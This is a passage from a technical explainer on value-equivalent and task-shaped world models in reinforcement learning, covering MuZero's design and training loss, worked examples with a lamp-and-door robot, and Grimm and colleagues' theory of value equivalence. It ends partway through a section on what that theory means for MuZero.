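# Value-equivalent and task-shaped world models in reinforcement learning

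## What is a world model, and what does it mean for a task to shape it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers attach to outcomes, such as scoring points in a game or putting a parcel in the right bin. Some agents learn only which actions lead to reward. Others also learn a world model, which lets them predict the consequences of their actions. A robot that can predict whether tilting a tray will spill the cup on it has a world model that covers at least trays and cups.

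Designers often train a world model to predict everything the agent will observe. They can instead train it to be right only about what affects reward in the training task, which makes it a task-shaped model. The best-known agent with such a model is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari video games. The theory of value equivalence deals with when such a model is good enough.

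The meaning of "world model" has broadened. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This includes video generators that have never taken actions as input. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this broad sense from an older, narrower one, which an agent needs for planning: a world model must predict what would happen if the agent took certain actions, and how good the outcome would be.

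### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes everything about the present that matters for what happens next. In each state the agent picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and lands in a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. (A real robot seldom sees the whole state. Its camera may show a door that looks like a dozen other doors, and it needs some memory of where it has been to tell them apart. The definitions carry over, with extra bookkeeping.)

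A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry.

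The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The sum has infinitely many terms, which looks like bad news for anyone who wants to compute it. The way round is the Bellman operator, which replaces a state's value by its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

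$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Here $v$ can be any guess about the values, and applying the operator repeatedly makes it converge to $v_\pi$. Taking the maximum over all actions, instead of the average over the policy's actions, makes the guess converge to the best achievable values. Each application then reduces the largest error in the guess to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. An agent that has these optimal values and knows $r$ and $p$ acts optimally if it always picks the action with the largest reward plus discounted next value.

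### A robot, a door and a lamp

Suppose a robot is either at a bench or at a door, and a lamp is either red or blue, which gives four states. The robot has two actions: "move" takes it from the bench to the door or back without changing the lamp, and "press" switches the lamp's color without moving the robot. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the door and 0 for each step it begins at the bench. The discount factor is 0.9.

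The best plan is to go to the door and then press forever, since pressing is the only action that keeps the robot in place. At the door this earns $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=1/(1-0.9)=10$. At the bench the robot earns nothing for the one step it takes to reach the door, so the value is $0.9\times 10=9$. Applying the Bellman operator repeatedly approaches the same values gradually. If we start from a guess of zero everywhere, the value at the door goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, and at the bench it goes 0, 0.9, 1.71 and so on towards 9.

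The value of taking each action once and behaving optimally afterwards is:

| Position | Lamp | Move | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Red | 9.1 | 10 |
| Door | Blue | 9.1 | 10 |
| Bench | Red | 9 | 8.1 |
| Bench | Blue | 9 | 8.1 |

The lamp changes colour at every step of the best plan, but it does not affect the values. A model with only two states, bench and door, in which "move" swaps them and "press" does nothing, gives the same optimal values as the full model with four. The reduction is trivial with one lamp, but with ten lamps the full model would have 2,048 states and the small one would still have two.

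### Learning with a model and without one

A model-free agent learns values, or a policy, directly from experience. In the lamp world it might end up with only the eight numbers in the table. A model-based agent learns approximations of $p$ and $r$ and works out values or actions from those. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a loop of collecting data in the environment, updating the model and updating the policy. The agent may use the model to search through possible futures each time it has to act, or to generate imaginary experience and train a policy on that, as in Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991.

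The usual reason to use a model is to reduce how much real experience an agent needs. Murphy points out that Rainbow, a strong model-free agent for Atari games, needs millions of frames, or many days of play, where a person needs minutes. He also mentions that an agent planning at the moment of decision can train its model on data without rewards, then use that model to pursue any reward it is given. This advantage matters more for the relation between knowledge and goals.

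Whether that works depends on what the designers trained the model to predict. If the training error covers the whole observation, and the robot's camera shows the lamp, the model has to learn what "press" does to the lamp. If the error covers only reward and value, then once the values have settled at those in the table, getting the lamp completely wrong doesn't increase the error. The model could still include the lamp, but training doesn't push it to.

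### Why something has to go

An agent in the physical world cannot, even in principle, have a model big enough to hold everything. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains, an environment that contains the agent has more capacity than the agent does. The agent's model is therefore an approximation, and something has to determine which details it keeps. People who build models by hand are used to making this choice. A weather model, in Zhu's example, captures the aspects of the atmosphere that bear on the forecast. Which details can be left out depends on the task. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), the logo on a container is irrelevant to whether a cup will spill but essential if the robot has to identify a reagent.

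A training error that weights all observations equally is a poor way to decide what a model should represent. Suppose a ball covers four pixels of a 100-by-100 image. A model that reproduces the background perfectly but omits the ball gets 99.96% of the pixels right, yet it is useless for playing catch. Murphy notes more generally that a model with limited capacity may use it to represent the background, because that reduces the error more than representing small moving objects does. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that limited capacity is better used to represent what planning will use.

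Even a model with enough capacity to fit its data perfectly can produce a terrible plan. Suppose the lamp robot's data all come from a robot that already follows the best plan, moving whenever it is at the bench and pressing whenever it is at the door. The next position in those data is always the door, so a model that ignores the action and always predicts "door" is never wrong about position. But a planner using this model would value both actions at the bench at 9, because both appear to lead to the door, and so may choose to press. The robot would then stay at the bench, pressing for ever and earning nothing. The model predicts what tends to follow in the data but not what would follow if the agent did something else, a distinction drawn by Yu and colleagues.

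There is a theorem that links accuracy to planning, and it is instructive to see how little it gives in such a case. In the version that Wei and colleagues reproduce, the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

plus a second term that grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\epsilon$ bounds the model's average error on the data (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). For the robot at the bench the first term is zero, because the fit is perfect. The second is infinite, because the robot in the data never once pressed there. Even without that problem the bound is loose. In the lamp world the factor in front of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is about 127, while no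 return can exceed 10, so the bound rules out nothing until $\epsilon$ falls below roughly 0.006.

According to Wei and colleagues, Lambert and others found in 2020 that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the agent's return. They named this problem objective mismatch, since the model is trained for one objective and the policy for another. Small errors also compound. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole sequence of 100 steps right only about 37% of the time. Planning makes errors more harmful, because the planner searches for whatever the model rates highest. If the model wrongly predicts a large reward after some rarely tried action, its average accuracy hardly drops, but the planner chooses that action.

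A model that was accurate everywhere would be sufficient for planning, though Yu and colleagues add that such accuracy is neither necessary nor, with finite capacity, achievable. But a model that is accurate only where the current task needs it may work poorly when circumstances change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes this point about models that overfit to the situations the agent's policy visits. Such overfitting is often acceptable in a single fixed task but becomes a critical problem once the environment shifts.

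### Knowledge and goals

Many arguments about AI treat what an agent knows and what it wants as independent. The most famous is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Task-shaped models put this independence in doubt, because the reward partly determines what the agent knows. How far can knowledge and goals vary independently in agents that learn, and how are those arguments affected if the two are only partly independent?

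The picture of two independent parts appears in both standard notation and decision theory. Zhu's objective for an agent that must handle many tasks in many environments puts the task label on the reward and the environment label on the dynamics. This notation describes the problem the agent faces, but leaves open how the agent solves it. In decision theory, *General agents contain world models* (2025) explains, a result of Leonard Savage's makes it possible to fit a unique utility function and a unique set of beliefs to an agent's choices, such that the agent behaves as if it maximised that utility given those beliefs. But the same paper notes that the fitted beliefs do not show what the agent has learned about the true dynamics.

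An agent's knowledge can be separable from its goal in two senses. It is **separable in content** if the agent has learned enough to work out good behaviour for a different goal. It is **separable in structure** if the agent holds its knowledge and its goal in distinct parts, so that an engineer can replace one and keep the other.

The lamp world shows that an agent can have either property without the other. If the robot has the two-state model and a separate list of rewards, an engineer can swap the list, so the agent is separable in structure. The robot can work out what to do if the new list rewards being at the bench, but not if it rewards keeping the lamp blue, because the model doesn't include the lamp. Separability in content always depends on the range of new goals considered.

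In the reverse case, an agent has learned all about the lamp, but its knowledge and goal are stored in the same numbers, so there is no separate list to swap. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this is roughly true of agents based on language models, whose beliefs and intents are overlapping features that nobody can control independently. Its evidence for this comes mostly from studies of how such models encode facts and respond to instructions to deceive, so it bears only indirectly on whether one could swap an agent's goal. Belief-desire-intention agents, an older design, are at the other extreme because the programmer represents their beliefs and goals separately. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), only a few projects have tried to learn the desires from data.

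Each of the eight numbers in the model-free robot's table mixes reward and dynamics, but someone who knows the reward can partly separate them. Pressing at the door is worth 10, and 1 of that is immediate reward, so the next state must be worth $9/0.9=10$. Only the door is worth that, so pressing must leave the robot at the door. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that chooses between two treatments. If we know the agent's utility, we can infer its implicit estimates of the treatments' effects from the point at which it switches between them. The method fails for the lamp. Red and blue have the same numbers in every row, so we can't work out from the table what pressing does to the colour.

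## How does MuZero learn a model without predicting what it will see?

MuZero trains on the same kinds of numbers as in the lamp robot's table: rewards, values and preferences among actions. From these it learns a model good enough to search many moves ahead, although its training never compares a predicted observation with a real one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which takes most of its design from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program.

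### AlphaZero and its simulator

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It starts with the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a search that uses these outputs to choose which lines of play to examine. It plays against itself, and training then pushes the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the results of the games. The network improves by imitating the search because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone.

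The trained program played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion shogi program. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero uses a simulator for the rules of the game and a network to estimate which positions are good. During the search, the simulator works out the position after each move, lists the legal moves and detects the end of the game. Because the simulator and network are separate, an engineer could make a program that tries to lose at chess by keeping the part of the simulator that moves the pieces, reversing the scoring and retraining the network. MuZero has no simulator, so it learns a substitute from the same errors that train its estimates of which positions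 are good.

### Three functions

MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state, a vector of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

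The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. MuZero uses real observations only to compute $s^0$. To predict the result of five particular actions, it applies $g$ five times, once for each action, starting from $s^0$ and then using the state from the previous step. It does not have to predict the resulting observations.

For Atari games, $h$ receives the last 32 frames at 96 by 96 pixels, together with the last 32 actions, and reduces them to a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The grid's 9,216 numbers are less than 1% of the input. In Go, the latent state has 256 numbers for every point on the board, which is more than enough to hold the whole position, so a lack of space doesn't explain any information the model leaves out there.

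### Searching over latent states

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The root is $s^0$, each branch is an action, and each node holds a latent state. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations for each move in the board games and 50 in Atari, where there are fewer actions.

A simulation starts at the root and at each node follows the action with the highest score:

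$$\bar Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average return after taking the action in earlier simulations, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $N$ is the number of simulations that took the action. $P$ is the policy prior, the network's initial estimate of which actions are good. The factor $c$ grows slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to just under 1.3 after 800 simulations.

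Suppose that at some node 7 simulations have taken "move", with an average of 0.8, and 2 have taken "press", with an average of 0.5. The prior gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The scores are then about 1.08 and 1.00, so the next simulation takes "move". Each visit shrinks the bonus for "move", and if the averages stay the same, the simulation after that also takes "move" and the third takes "press". If the prior had given "press" only 0.04, a search of 50 simulations would not visit it again. The prior therefore largely determines which parts of its model MuZero uses.

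When the path reaches an action that no simulation has tried at that node, $g$ computes the reward and the new latent state, and $f$ computes a prior and a value for that state. The search then adds the discounted predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value at the end, and uses the total to update the averages on the way back to the root. After all the simulations have run, MuZero chooses its real action according to how many visits each action at the root received.

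Without a simulator, the search can consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues exclude illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, where the environment provides the legal moves. The network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training data. Training treats a finished game as a state that repeats forever, so the model learns to keep predicting the same value after checkmate. MuZero is often described as playing without the rules, which is nearly right, because it is given only the legal moves in the current position and has to learn everything else.

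### The training loss

MuZero stores the games it plays. To train, it picks a moment $t$ from a stored game, encodes the observations up to then, and feeds the model the next $K$ actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$. The loss adds up the errors in all the predictions along the way:

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

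(The published formula starts the reward sum at $k=0$ too, but the model predicts a reward only after an action.) The last term discourages large weights. The others compare predictions with three targets:

- The reward target $u$ is the reward that the environment really gave. In the board games Schrittwieser and colleagues leave this term out, since nothing happens until the final result.
- The policy target $\pi$ is the share of visits that each action received in the search at that moment of the game.
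- The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the next $n=10$ real rewards plus the value $\nu$ that the search found $n$ steps later:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

The search results stored with a game become outdated as the network improves. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze therefore reruns the search on old observations with the latest network. It keeps the recorded actions and rewards but updates the training targets, using the new search policy in 80% of updates and taking the value at the end of $z$ from a recent copy of the network. It also reuses data more, drawing an average of two training samples per stored state, compared with 0.1 in the standard version.

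### One training example

The lamp world is small enough to work through an update by hand, here with $K=2$, $n=2$ and a discount of 0.9. The robot is at the bench and the lamp is red. It moves to the door and then presses three times, so its rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Suppose training is only partly complete and the search values every state at the door at 8, when the true value is 10.

The value target for the bench is $0+0.9\times1+0.81\times8=7.38$. For the door it is $1+0.9\times1+0.81\times8=8.38$, both before and after the first press. With some made-up predictions, the update compares these numbers:

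| Step | Action fed in | Reward: predicted, real | Value: predicted, target | Probability of "move": predicted, from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 6.0, 7.38 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| 1 | move | 0.2, 0 | 7.5, 8.38 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| 2 | press | 0.7, 1 | 7.8, 8.38 | 0.3, 0.2 |

If we use squared errors for rewards and values, the rewards contribute 0.13 to the loss and the values contribute 3.02. For the policy, MuZero uses the cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. The three policies contribute 1.77, so the total loss is 4.92, not counting the penalty on the weights.

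Training then computes how each weight affected the loss (the gradient) and changes the weights to reduce it. For example, the model predicted a second reward of 0.7, but the actual reward was 1. The prediction came from applying $g$ twice to $h$'s encoding of the bench, so the correction goes back through both applications of $g$ and into $h$. This changes how the robot encodes what it sees at the bench, so that the model better predicts the reward at the door.

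The press turned the lamp blue, but every number in the table could be the same if the press had not affected the lamp.

### What the loss never asks for

The loss has no term for predicting the next observation. It also doesn't compare $s^1$, the latent state that $g$ predicts after "move", with the one that $h$ produces when the robot gets to the door and looks. EfficientZero, a successor, adds that comparison, but in MuZero the two vectors can be quite different as long as $f$ predicts the right policy and value from both. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has no environment semantics attached to it and that its only purpose is to predict policies, values and rewards.

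Later observations affect training indirectly. When the robot reached the door, it encoded the camera image and searched from there, and the results of that search became training targets. Two images that lead to the same search results produce the same targets. Apart from the penalty on the weights, every gradient that shapes the latent state comes from a reward, a game result or the outcome of a search. If the designers changed the reward, these targets would change even if the robot saw the same images.

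The model can still be detailed. In Go, where a single stone can decide which move is best, a network probably could not predict the search's choices five moves ahead without keeping track of most of the board. The loss just doesn't require the model to keep more than those predictions need. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proved that a simplified version of this loss, with no policy term, puts an upper limit on how far the model is from giving the agent's current policy its true values.

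### Forerunners

Four earlier systems had much of MuZero's idea. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) wrote repeated Bellman updates as layers of a neural network, so that ordinary training could adjust the rewards and transitions used for planning, which did not have to be the true ones. Its planner had to cover every state at once, which restricts it to small worlds such as grids. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) ran a model over abstract states and trained it only to make its imagined rewards add up to the real returns. It had no actions, so it could estimate values but not choose what to do. *Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) tied each abstract step to a real action, which let the agent look ahead before acting. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) put the search tree inside the network and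 trained through the whole tree. MuZero added a learned policy and AlphaZero's much larger search.

### Results

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) published the *MuZero* results in *Nature* in December 2020. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go, with a smaller network. Although it trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, searching with its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's search with a perfect simulator when given up to ten seconds per move in Go.

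On 57 Atari games, scored so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%, MuZero reached a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. With 200 million frames, a little over a month of play, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier agent with that much data.

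MuZero still scored below the human tester in six games, and scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get a long series of steps right before earning any points. This may be hard to learn with MuZero's loss because, until the agent first scores, a model can fit the reward and value targets perfectly by always predicting zero, without representing the ladders, the key or the skull that kills the player.

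The learned model's contribution to play is less clear in Atari than in Go. In Atari, more search before each move helped only a little, with no gain beyond about 100 simulations, and the trained network did well using only its first guess. The search seems to matter more during training. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's loss with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and removed the search. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They conjecture that search provides better targets to learn from. This is plausible, but the change removed the model's training, the search and the policy target all at once, so it can't show which made the difference.

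### Later versions

The original dynamics function always predicts the same outcome for the same action, which suits chess but not games with dice. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a later version for stochastic environments and another that controls the bit rate in video compression. According to *TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025), UniZero is a MuZero built around a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and handles both discrete actions and continuous ones, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. The search can also use far fewer than 800 simulations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Danihelka and others in which an improved search played Go well with only two or four.

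Malmsten and Böhmer's system, TransZero, speeds up the search by using a transformer to produce a whole section of the tree at once. MuZero has to compute its imagined states one after another, because each depends on the one before. TransZero trained about 11 times as fast as MuZero on a simulated moon landing and 2.5 times as fast in a small grid world, with about the same final scores. Both environments are simple, so it is not yet known whether the speed-up carries over to anything as complicated as Go.

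## When is a model good enough for planning?

MuZero shows that an agent can plan well with a model that was not trained to predict observations, but it does not establish which model errors are harmless. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues proposed a test for this called value equivalence, which they relaxed in two later papers.

### Models that give the same updates

A value-based planner uses its model only to compute Bellman updates. If two models give the same updates, the planner reaches the same plan with either, however much they differ in other ways.

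Here a model is a pair $\tilde m=(\tilde r,\tilde p)$, with a reward for each state and action and a probability for each next state. Its Bellman operator $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is the usual one with $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ in place of the real rewards and dynamics. Choose a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal V$ of functions that each assign a number to every state. The model is value equivalent to the environment for those sets if

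$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal V$$

The functions can assign any numbers at all. They don't have to be the values of some policy.

The frozen-lamp model matches the lamp world except that pressing never changes the lamp. If $v$ is 5 at the door and 2 at the bench, whatever the lamp's colour, then the update for pressing at the door is $1+0.9\times5=5.5$ both in reality and in the model. If $v$ is instead 1 when the lamp is blue and 0 when it is red, then the real update for pressing at the door when the lamp is red is 1.9, because the lamp turns blue, but the model's update is 1. So the frozen-lamp model is value equivalent for functions that depend only on position, but not for functions that depend on the lamp.

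Position is enough to find the best plan. A planner that starts from zero everywhere and always takes the better action computes the same values for both colours at every update, so every function it produces depends only on position. The frozen-lamp model therefore reproduces the whole sequence of functions. Grimm and colleagues point out that, in general, a planner behaves the same with the real environment as with any model that is equivalent to it for all policies and for every function the planner passes through. However, nobody knows those functions before planning.

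### How many models pass

Each policy or function we add to the sets gives a model more equations to satisfy, so the class of equivalent models can only shrink. The true model always passes. If the sets contain every policy and every function, it is the only one that does. To see why, let $v$ be 1 in a single state $s'$ and 0 everywhere else, and let the policy always take action $a$. The update is then $r(s,a)+\gamma p(s'\mid s,a)$. With $v=0$ it is just $r(s,a)$. A model that gets both updates right has the right reward and the right probability of reaching $s'$, and we can repeat this for every state and action. (If the agent's network can't represent the true model, then no model passes.)

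Much smaller sets have the same effect. Once the rewards are right, a model that is equivalent for a few functions is also equivalent for all their weighted sums. One policy for each action is also enough, because any policy is a mixture of actions in each state. For the lamp robot, the policies "always move" and "always press" are enough.

Grimm and colleagues also put a limit on how much freedom remains. Suppose we know the rewards, and the sets contain $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of them a combination of the others. Then the dimension of the class, meaning how many numbers in the model we could still vary independently, is at most

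$$|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big)$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. The lamp robot has four states and two actions, which makes eight state-action pairs. Each pair has three free probabilities, since the fourth is whatever makes them sum to one, so a model has 24 free numbers before we impose any constraint. With both policies in the set, $m=2$. One function gives a bound of 24, which is no help, two functions give 16, three give 8, and four give 0, which leaves only the true model. With "always press" as the only policy, even four functions leave the bound at 16, because they put no constraint on what happens when the robot moves.

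The bound is loose because it doesn't use the fact that probabilities sum to one and can't be negative. For the functions that depend only on position, the bound is 16, since two of them generate all the rest (one that is 1 at the door, one that is 1 at the bench). But in a model that is right about position, only eight numbers are still free: the probability that the lamp is blue after each of the eight state-action pairs.

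### The most accurate model can be the wrong choice

The standard way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. This works if the agent can represent the true model and has enough data. But when the agent can't represent the true model, maximum likelihood may reject a model that would have been perfect for planning.

Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. The agent always goes from $s_2$ and $s_3$ to $s_1$, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it arrives there. In $s_1$ it chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, and the better action is the one more likely to return it directly to $s_1$. The agent's models must give $s_1$ and $s_3$ the same probability after any action in $s_1$. The value-equivalent fit in the table is for all policies and a single function, which is 1 at $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere.

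| | After $a$: probability of $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ | After $b$: probability of $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value-equivalent fit | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of $s_2$ exactly right and splits the remaining probability evenly, so it underestimates how often $a$ leads back to $s_1$, and the agent chooses $b$. The other fit describes $a$ badly, since it rules out $s_2$, where $a$ leads 40% of the time. But it leads the agent to choose $a$, which is the right choice because, with a discount of 0.9, always choosing $a$ in $s_1$ is worth 7.06 and always choosing $b$ is worth 6.10.

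No model in this restricted class is exactly equivalent, because none can give $s_1$ a probability above 0.5. If the true probabilities for $a$ were 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an exactly equivalent model would exist. Maximum likelihood would still select a different model, with an estimated 0.25 chance of returning, and planning with that model would select $b$.

To test whether this matters outside a made-up example, Grimm and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments. In Four Rooms, an agent walks through a grid of 68 squares to a rewarding corner. In Catch, it moves a paddle under a falling ball, and in Cart-pole it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. They collected a million transitions from an agent acting at random, fitted a model with each method, planned with it, and ran the resulting policy in the real environment. They also varied the models' capacity. In Four Rooms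 and Catch, a model had to sort the states into a limited number of categories and predict the next state from the category alone.

In one set of experiments, the functions were the true values of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalent models led to better policies than maximum likelihood throughout, especially when capacity was smallest. This comparison is a bit unfair because computing true values requires the real environment, which gave the value-equivalent models information that the maximum-likelihood models didn't have. A second set avoided this problem by using functions that the agent could produce itself, such as clusters of similar states in Catch and randomly initialised neural networks in Cart-pole. Value equivalence still did much better in most of these comparisons, which is more convincing evidence.

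### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 theory leaves the choice of functions to the designer. With too few, the planner may run into a function for which the model is wrong, and with too many the agent has to learn the entire environment after all. In 2021 Grimm and colleagues removed the choice by requiring only that the model give each policy its true value function. A model is proper value equivalent for a set $\Pi$ of policies if

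$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

This definition is the limit of a series of intermediate ones. A model is order-$k$ value equivalent if $k$ updates in a row give the right result, even if the results along the way are wrong. The original definition is the case $k=1$. As $k$ grows, the result depends less on the starting function and converges to $v_\pi$.

A construction from their proofs shows how wrong such a model can be. Suppose the lamp robot's "press" button is broken, so it can only walk back and forth and we can ignore the lamp. Being at the door is worth $1+0.81+0.81^2+\dots\approx5.26$, and being at the bench is worth 4.74. Now take a model in which the robot never moves, but collects 0.526 per step at the door and 0.474 per step at the bench. This model gets every movement wrong, but it gives the correct values for the only possible policy, because $0.526/(1-0.9)=5.26$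 at the door and the same calculation works at the bench. Starting from zero, one update at the door gives 0.526 when it should give 1, so the model is not order-1 equivalent. Two updates give $0.526+0.9\times0.526=1$, which is correct. Since the real robot is back where it started after two steps, the model is order-2 equivalent for every function.

So the class of proper value-equivalent models can include models other than the true one, even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Any model in the class is still good enough for planning, because its best policy is also the best in reality. Suppose the model's best policy were not the best in reality. Then the truly best policy would have a higher real value in some state. But the model gives both policies their real values, so the truly best policy would also have a higher value in the model, and the other policy could not be the model's best.

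The proof compares only two policies, and in a finite environment both can be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. The model therefore only needs to be accurate for deterministic policies. This can allow more models, because a policy that varies its action in the same state can follow loops that no deterministic policy follows, and the model no longer has to be accurate for those loops. Grimm and colleagues tested whether this helps in a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. As they reduced the models' capacity, the advantage in plan quality of training for deterministic policies over training for all policies grew.

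In the same environment, they trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several values of $k$. The trained models differed more from one another as $k$ grew, and differed most under proper equivalence. One of the models trained for proper equivalence contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, but the errors cancelled out in the values. Some of this variation may come from models that were only approximately equivalent when training stopped, since in many environments, including the lamp world, matching the values of enough different policies leaves a model very little freedom.

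### Policies that look at the lamp

The frozen-lamp model gives the right values for every policy that ignores the lamp. Such a policy takes the same actions at the door whatever the colour, and likewise at the bench, so its value depends only on position, and the model is right about position. Now consider a robot that presses when the lamp is red and moves when it is blue:

| Position | Lamp | Real value | Value in the frozen-lamp model |
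|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Red | 5.74 | 10 |
| Door | Blue | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Bench | Red | 4.26 | 0 |
| Bench | Blue | 4.74 | 4.74 |

When the lamp is red, the real robot presses once, the lamp turns blue, and from then on the robot walks back and forth. In the model the lamp stays red, so the robot presses forever at either the door or the bench, which is ideal at the door but earns nothing at the bench.

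The lamp robot has 16 deterministic policies. Four of them ignore the lamp, and the frozen-lamp model gives the correct values for exactly those four. If we require correct values for all 16, solving the equations shows that the true model is the only one with the original four states that qualifies. A model therefore has to predict the lamp correctly once the set of policies includes some that react to it, even though the lamp never affects the reward.

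Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the policies under consideration as well as on the reward. Grimm and colleagues prove a theorem about states with two parts, such as position and lamp. If the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on the first part, then models that are wrong about the second part can still be proper value equivalent. Their proof uses models in which the second part jumps to a fixed setting at every step, as if the lamp turned red whatever the robot did. They give the background of an image as an example of an irrelevant feature, but the background becomes relevant if $\Pi$ includes a policy that turns left whenever there is a cloud in it.

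The frozen-lamp model also shows that the guarantee is stricter than planning requires, since the model is wrong about 12 of the 16 deterministic policies but still leads to the best plan. Grimm and colleagues argue that, without further information, no larger class of this kind is safe, because any policy we leave out might be the only optimal one. We have such information in the lamp world, where we know that the best policy ignores the lamp. An agent that is still learning usually lacks it.

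### What this means for MuZero

In practice an agent has neither the true values nor the real Bellman operator. Grimm and colleagues get around this with an inequality that holds for any guess $v$ at the values:

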